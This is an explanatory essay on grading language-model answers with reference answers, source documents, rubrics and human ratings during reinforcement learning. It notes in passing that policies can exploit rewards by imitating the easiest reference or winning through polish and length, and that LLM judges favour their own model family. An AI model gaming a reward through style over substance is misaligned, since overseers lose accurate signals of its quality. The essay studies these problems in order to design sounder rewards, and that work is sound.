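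The most expensive translations, written by translation specialists, were slightly worse references than a standard professional translation. Grading against the specialists' version gave an average correlation with human ratings of 0.147, compared with 0.154 for the standard one. The specialists had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made it harder to match the machine translations to them. The best text for a reader can therefore be a worse reference for grading if its phrasing is unusual.

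*References Matter* reports similar instability for summaries. Swapping one set of human references for another often changed the order in which ROUGE ranked summarization systems. ROUGE needed 5 to 10 references to rank the systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one. More references also improved agreement with people on summaries from older systems, but not on summaries from four recent language models. People often rated those models' summaries above the human references, so a difference from the reference can be an improvement.

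Writing five good references for every prompt is expensive. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model rewrite one human reference in ten ways, changing its word order, tone and formality. With the added references, automatic scores, including those from two LLM judges, agreed better with human ratings on translation, summaries and image captions. The improvement leveled off as the number of rewrites grew, and the researchers suggest that more than 20 is probably not worth the cost.

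They also found that scoring an answer by its best match with any reference works better than averaging its matches with all of them. On Chinese-to-English translation, using the best match raised the metrics' correlation with human judgments by 2.9 points on average, while averaging lowered it by 1.1. On a task with many acceptable answers, averaging can favor vague ones. Suppose three references each give different career advice. An answer that makes a strong case for one of them might have similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while a vague answer that touches on all three has 0.5 each time. Averaging gives the vague answer the higher score, 0.50 to 0.43, while using the best match gives the strong answer the higher score, 0.9 to 0.5. The risk of using the best match in training is that the policy only has to imitate whichever reference is easiest to imitate.

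Paraphrases change the wording of the original but keep its ideas. For example, ten paraphrases of a story about a cousin who chokes all include the choking. Zhang and colleagues tried ten such paraphrases with GPT-4 as the judge and measured a second rank correlation, Spearman's.

| References for GPT-4 | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 39.0 |
| One human reference | 24.9 | 40.0 |
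| Ten paraphrases of it | 27.4 | 43.8 |
| Response-adapted | 35.3 | 41.2 |

On summaries, paraphrases worked best. On stories, the human reference had lowered the judge's performance by 8.4 points, and paraphrases recovered only 2.5 of them, so the judge still did better with no reference. The comparison puts the paraphrases at a slight disadvantage because the researchers averaged the ten scores, which Tang and colleagues had found works worse than taking the best match.

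Three to seven references is a reasonable starting point for tasks like translation, where all good answers mean the same thing. For stories or advice, the number could be much higher. Those references should also differ in content, because five drafts from the same model may all share the same plot or recommendation.

A judge can also use several response-adapted references. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 revise an answer five times, each time for one quality such as accuracy or creativity, and took a majority vote over the resulting verdicts. Accuracy on MT-Bench rose only from 83.0% to 84.1%, though the method required five times as many revisions and judgments.

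### Showing the judge the source

When an answer has to be faithful to a document, the judge can check it against that document. This treats all faithful summaries alike, whichever facts they select. It also gives the judge no particular layout to reward, since a news article doesn't look like a summary.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on 1,100 claims from 11 datasets. Seeing the source document raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. A better judge didn't make up for a missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 without it did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash with it. The document also has to be the right one. In a test on answers to questions, a document from a different question increased false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

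Long source documents are harder for a judge to use. On one set of long-document summaries, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Selecting relevant passages can shorten the input with little loss of accuracy. When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source, though with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every reported error reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

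The source also matters when a system acts on the judge's criticism. In one experiment, a small model revised its answers to factual questions after reading a judge's report. The share of correct answers fell by 7.3 percentage points when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged without the background knowledge and rose by 15.7 points when it judged with it. Gemini's reports raised the share by only 1.3 points even with the knowledge, which is within the margin of error. The experiment didn't train the model, but it suggests that the right material helps only if the judge uses it well.

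A grader can use the source document to check whether a summary is accurate, but not whether it includes the right points or is easy to read. Stories, poems and most personal advice have no source to check against.

### Testing references by type of task

Since the effect differs so much between tasks and judges, a developer should measure it before using references in training. To do this, the developer collects pairs of answers from the policy and sorts them by type of request, such as factual questions, summaries, advice and fiction. As in HREF, the longer answers should be split evenly between the two sides of the comparison. Several people then choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the reference. If they saw it, they might favor answers that resemble it, which would make the reference look more useful than it is.

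The judge then grades every pair twice, once with the reference and once without, with otherwise identical instructions. Only the pairs where its verdict changes provide evidence. Suppose the verdict changes on 40 of 200 pairs of advice, and people agree with the reference-guided verdict on 26 of them and the reference-free verdict on 14. Agreement with people is then 6 percentage points higher with the reference, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 1%. A few dozen pairs per type are enough to detect only very large effects.

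The developer can then use references only for the types where they help. HREF's final method varies by type in a similar way, sometimes replacing the judge with a simple measure of similarity to the human answer, and agreement with people rose from 67.9% to 69.4%. But the researchers chose the methods and measured the improvement on the same pairs, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Choosing the methods on one half of the pairs and measuring the gain on the other half is safer.

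A check that takes less work can come before any of this. Two people independently write good answers to the same prompt, and the judge grades one answer using the other as the reference. If the judge often gives the graded answer a low score, it is penalizing legitimate differences, and the prompt needs several references, a source document or no reference at all.

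## Questions for which no good reference can exist

Five kinds of question cannot have a good reference, however much a developer spends. They differ from, say, an unusual tax question that lacks a reference only because nobody has paid a specialist to spend an hour or two answering it. A good reference must be correct, give the judge new information, and usually be better than answers that differ from it. Each of the five kinds rules out at least one of these conditions.

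| Kind of question | Example | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the person asking | A letter of condolence, career advice | Answers that differ are usually worse |
| People reasonably disagree about what is good | Whether doctors may help a dying patient to end their life | The reference is correct, in a sense people accept |
| Originality is the point | A poem unlike existing ones | Answers that differ are usually worse |
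| No available expert writes as good an answer as the policy | Some questions about health | Answers that differ are usually worse |
| The truth is not yet known | Next year's inflation, an unproved conjecture | Anyone can tell that the reference is correct |

The last two depend on timing. A forecast will have a reference once the outcome is known, and an expert answer that was a good reference for last year's policy may be worse than the answers from this year's policy.

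### Advice and condolences

Suppose someone wants help with a letter to a friend whose father has died. A good letter might recall the fishing trips the father took both families on. A reference written for another mourner would contain different memories, so a judge comparing the two would find the biggest differences in the lines that make the letter good.

The same problem affects questions that look factual. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. One surgeon explained that the right answer about swimming after surgery depends on where the patient lives, because a rural patient may swim in a borewell and a city patient in a pool. A reference that covered both would be longer than either patient needs.

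However, much of an answer doesn't depend on the person, and a reference can specify that part. One draft in the same study wrongly told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, which is an error for any patient. If the prompt contains the personal details, an expert can also write a reference for that person. This helps a lot with career advice, where a wrong deadline or notice period can be expensive. It does little for the letter of condolence, whose few facts are already in the prompt. Tone is a large part of what the friend needs from that letter, so a judge that ignored tone would be grading the wrong thing.

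Some readers also care who wrote a personal text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analyzed nearly 7,500 applications to a master's program in public policy. The arrival of ChatGPT improved the writing in the essays, but applicants with AI-written essays got in less often than comparable applicants who hadn't used AI. In an experiment, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed a machine had written. A reference for the essay's content can't address an objection to who wrote it.

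### Contested moral questions

Two careful essays on assisted dying can reach opposite conclusions. If the reference supports one conclusion, the judge has grounds to mark down the essay that reaches the other, and training would teach the policy to take the reference's side.

People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about which argument is better, and some evidence suggests that they do. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors of contract law, who wrote 40 typical student questions, answered them, and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. When two professors saw the same pair, one answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from a colleague, they chose the same answer about 77% of the time on questions of legal policy, about 68% on cases and statutes, and about 65% on doctrine and hypothetical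 cases. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that two opposing arguments can both be good.

Part of that agreement arises because both professors tend to prefer the model's answers. Two professors who each chose Gemini three times in four, for unrelated reasons, would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. The 77% agreement on policy questions is well above that, which suggests a common standard, but the 65% on doctrine is barely above it. The professors also share a training and a casebook. Members of the public agree less when a request is open-ended. On the HREF instructions, Lyu and colleagues found that annotators agreed on 62.6% of brainstorming pairs, compared with 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data.

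A developer could therefore replace the reference essay with an outline of the strongest arguments on each side, and have the judge check whether an answer states them accurately. That works for a request to explain the debate, but it doesn't give the judge a way to grade an answer that has to take a position, for example when someone asks whether to support their mother's wish to die.

### Poems unlike existing ones

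If the request is for a poem unlike any other, resemblance to the reference is a sign of failure. The developer could instead penalize answers that are too similar to a library of existing poems. This would catch copying, but it wouldn't penalize a random string of words.

A better defense of references is that good writing has qualities a model can learn from examples. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three chatbots for short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Two groups of readers then compared the passages blind. When the chatbots had only instructions and a few examples, the 28 readers with graduate degrees in creative writing showed a roughly eightfold preference for the human passages on quality, while the 516 general readers preferred the chatbots' prose. After the researchers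 trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages. The estimated probability of choosing the AI passage was 58% for the trained readers and 70% for the others.

The model clearly learned something about prose from the books that it hadn't learned from instructions, including how to avoid clichés. But the task was to sound like a known author, so the result is weaker evidence about a poem that should sound like nobody else. It also shows how much depends on who does the grading. General readers hardly agreed about the quality of the chatbots' first attempts (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.41 among trained readers. A policy rewarded by the general readers' votes would have learned to write prose that trained writers disliked.

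### When the policy writes better answers than the experts

Physicians' results on HealthBench show how an expert reference can become outdated. In tests with models from September 2024, doctors' unaided answers scored lowest, but doctors who edited a model's answer improved it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored above the doctors' answers, and doctors who worked from these newer answers no longer improved on them.

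Later comparisons gave similar results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version built for clinicians and 48.1 in its basic form. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as the doctors, at 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored lower, at 36.1. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those that other physicians had written without AI. OpenAI designed all of these tests and sells the winning models, but the law professors had no such interest. They preferred the models' answers in 75% of comparisons and flagged 3.5% of those answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their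 colleagues' answers.

If a policy's answers are better than the doctor's, a judge that rewards agreement with the doctor will train the policy to write worse answers. The doctor's answer may also give a strong judge no new information.

An expert who writes a worse answer than a model can still know something the model doesn't. In the cataract study, other surgeons rated the answers surgeons wrote unaided below the model drafts that surgeons had edited, for accuracy, completeness and safety. But the surgeons who edited the drafts caught the mistake about needles and the advice to fast for six hours before an operation that requires only two hours of fasting. A model's draft corrected by an expert can therefore be a better reference than either could write alone.

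Busy experts who make references by editing drafts correct too little. Sharma and colleagues found that surgeons changed only 34 of 144 drafts when they could edit the text directly. One surgeon would have recommended washing the hair after two weeks, but he left a draft that said one week because it wasn't completely wrong. A judge using that draft as the reference would mark down an answer that gave the surgeon's own advice of two weeks.

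*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) instead compares AI systems' work with professionals' work without assuming that the professionals made no errors, and adds a rubric so that the comparison also reflects the task's requirements. This is sensible for comparing systems. In training, the judge would need a rubric good enough to show when a departure from the expert's work is an improvement, and a developer with such a rubric would need the expert's work much less.

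### Do experts prefer the substance or the polish?

These preferences would be weak evidence against expert references if the experts were responding to length and tone. Length matters a great deal on HealthBench. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the benchmark's hardest questions before and after subtracting about 7.8 points for every additional 1,000 characters.

| Model | HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
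|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 |

KMed-31B falls from first to last of these three because its answers average about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. Grading by the physicians' criteria still favors long answers, since a longer answer has more chances to meet them. This may also explain why the doctors' edits stopped helping, because shortening an answer can lower its score even when it is good for the patient. The cataract surgeons mostly shortened the drafts they edited, from 356 characters to 264 on average, and said patients prefer a short answer.

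Human experts' ratings show some of the same tendencies. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior diabetes doctors rate answers to patients' questions about glucose readings. Answers from a system built on GPT-5.1 averaged 4.37 out of 5, while the doctors' own answers averaged 3.58. The system's lead was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points, compared with 0.56 for accuracy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of similar comparisons, suggests that stock phrases such as "I can imagine this is difficult" helped chatbots get higher empathy ratings.

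The system's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 73, but Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the gap in overall quality. That check is useful but limited, because few doctors wrote answers as long as the system's. Other details suggest that the raters weren't assessing accuracy very precisely. Two doctors rating the same answer hardly agreed about its accuracy (0.09, where 1 is perfect), and raters guessed correctly 87.5% of the time whether a person or a machine had written an answer. Of the 23 written comments on safety, 15 concerned who qualifies for a type of diabetes drug under British weight rules, and 13 of those were about the system's answers. Raters can easily miss an error like that in a warm, well-organized reply, even though it is easy to check against the rules.

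Readers can also prefer a more polished version of the same text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific texts with versions that a language model had been told to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, above all for clarity, and were divided over which seemed more trustworthy. This preference is reasonable because clarity helps readers, but it doesn't measure the quality of the science. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own field, often spending more than an hour on each comparison. The model they rated highest, Claude Opus 4.1, stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy.

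The law study has the best evidence that substance matters. The researchers matched the models' answers to the professors' in length and structure. They then predicted the result of each comparison from surface measures such as length, organization and confidence of tone, and the models won more often than predicted. Unmeasured features of style could explain some of the remainder, but they would not easily explain the models' lower rate of harmful answers. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians vote between chatbots. Bold type and lists were associated with votes, but adjusting for style left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96. This is weaker evidence here because the chatbots were compared only with each other, not with doctors.

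Longer answers don't always win, either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT with answers of 77 words, compared with ChatGPT's 186. Experts' preference for model answers therefore seems to depend partly on substance and partly on presentation, and the balance differs between studies. So an expert's whole answer can be a poor standard for a developer to use, even when the expert's corrections of fact are still valuable.

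### Forecasts and open problems

Nobody can write a reference for next year's inflation that is known to be correct. An economist's forecast would be available, but a judge that rewarded agreement with it would also reward the economist's mistakes. A reference can contain what people know today, such as the current rate and how often past forecasts missed by more than a point, and the judge can mark down an answer that gets these wrong. For an unproved conjecture, the reference could list partial results and failed approaches, which would help the judge catch a proof that repeats a known error. In both cases, the judge still can't check the central claim against the reference.

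Graders can use other evidence to check a claim that has no good reference answer. In mathematics, they can use a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A confident tone in the accompanying text doesn't affect the result, so polish can't earn the reward. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. The checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting or an explanation is clear. If an LLM judge scores those qualities, style can affect that part of the reward.

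For forecasts, developers can wait for the outcome and use the Brier score, which is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and an overconfident 95% has one of about 0.27.

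But on any one question, the overconfident forecast does better 70% of the time. The policy must be trained on many questions before the reward reliably favors honest probabilities over overconfident ones. Waiting for outcomes is slow, but a developer can instead use events that happened after the policy's training data ended. A developer can't use outcomes to grade the explanation that comes with a forecast. A persuasive account of why inflation must rise doesn't affect the Brier score, so it earns reward only if a judge grades it separately.

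### Sources, criteria and ratings

No proof checker can verify advice or moral arguments, and their outcomes are hard to observe. A source document lets the judge check factual claims, as in the tests on summaries, but not whether the answer selects and emphasizes the right facts. Every sentence of an answer can be faithful to the source while the most important fact is hard to find among unimportant ones.

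Several experts can also agree on criteria without writing a model answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, found that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between automatic graders and people more than anything else does. Human graders need a rubric too. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, a single professor's grades correlated with the others' at only 0.58. But the review also found that no rubric judge yet resists manipulation. When attorneys ranked answers of three known quality levels, pairwise comparisons recovered the right order better than rubric scores did.

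Criteria tend to reward what an answer includes, so the policies trained by Mahmoud and colleagues learned to write answers that were more complete but worse overall. Criteria also leave a judge free to prefer familiar writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), LLM judges ranked medical answers using five explicit criteria. They placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families placed the same answers. Seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers without the criteria, so the criteria weren't the cause.

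The experts also need to know the particular subject. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) showed experts a model's reasoning when the model disagreed with their verdict, and they deferred to the model more often when the question was outside their exact specialty. Criteria drafted by a model and approved by experts from neighboring specialties may therefore reflect the model's preferences more than the experts'.

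The person who asked for a letter or personal advice is the best judge of some of its qualities, because only they know whether the letter sounds like them or the advice addresses what they were worried about. But they usually can't tell whether a medical or legal claim is true, and presentation affects their judgment too. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, bold type and varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of votes. *WorldPM* (2025) found that adjusting for length and formatting substantially changed results on votes from the public and on GPT-4's verdicts, but hardly changed them on carefully collected expert ratings. Asking people again after they have acted on the advice might help, because by then they can judge it more by whether it worked than by how well it read.

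### Grading a piece of advice in two parts

Most requests in these five groups involve some claims that a judge can check, so the developer can grade those separately. Suppose a parent of two young children asks whether to leave an office job for a teacher-training course, and attaches their employment contract and the course brochure. Applications close on May 15 and the course starts on September 10. The contract requires three months' notice, and anyone who leaves before September 1 must repay $6,000 of training costs.

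The first part of the grade covers what follows from the documents. A short reference lists four points: apply by May 15, give three months' notice, avoid leaving before September 1 because of the $6,000, and therefore resign between June 1 and June 9. The judge counts the points an answer gets right, subtracts one for each false statement about the documents, and divides by four to get a score, F. Headings, sympathy and extra length don't raise F.

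The second part covers whether the advice is wise for this person, meaning how it weighs a year without pay against a job they might enjoy more and whether it considers the children. No reference can settle this, so a program removes the formatting from the answers and several people who have advised career changers compare them in pairs. J is the share of comparisons an answer wins. The answers still differ in length and tone, so J partly measures style.

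The total is F + 0.2 × J. Each factual point is worth 0.25 and the whole range of J is worth only 0.2, so charm can't make up for a missing fact. Here are the advantages in GRPO's simple form, using invented scores for three answers.

| Answer | F | J | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, all four points | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.04 | +0.02 |
| Polished, omits the $6,000 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
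| Polished, all four points | 1.00 | 0.6 | 1.12 | +0.10 |

If J were the whole reward, the answer that could cost the parent $6,000 would rank first. With F included, it ranks last. But the polished answer with all four points still beats the plain one, and if the raters preferred it for its tone, training will reward that tone. Once the policy reliably gets the facts right, every answer to this prompt will have the same F, and the training signal will come entirely from J.

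The developer can then set the weight on J to zero. Prompts where every answer is factually correct would no longer affect training, so the policy would not be rewarded for charm, but it would also stop learning to give wiser advice. J is worth keeping if the raters' choices stay the same when someone rewrites the same advice in a plainer or warmer tone. The developer can test this on a few dozen pairs before training, and should repeat the test on the policy's later answers.
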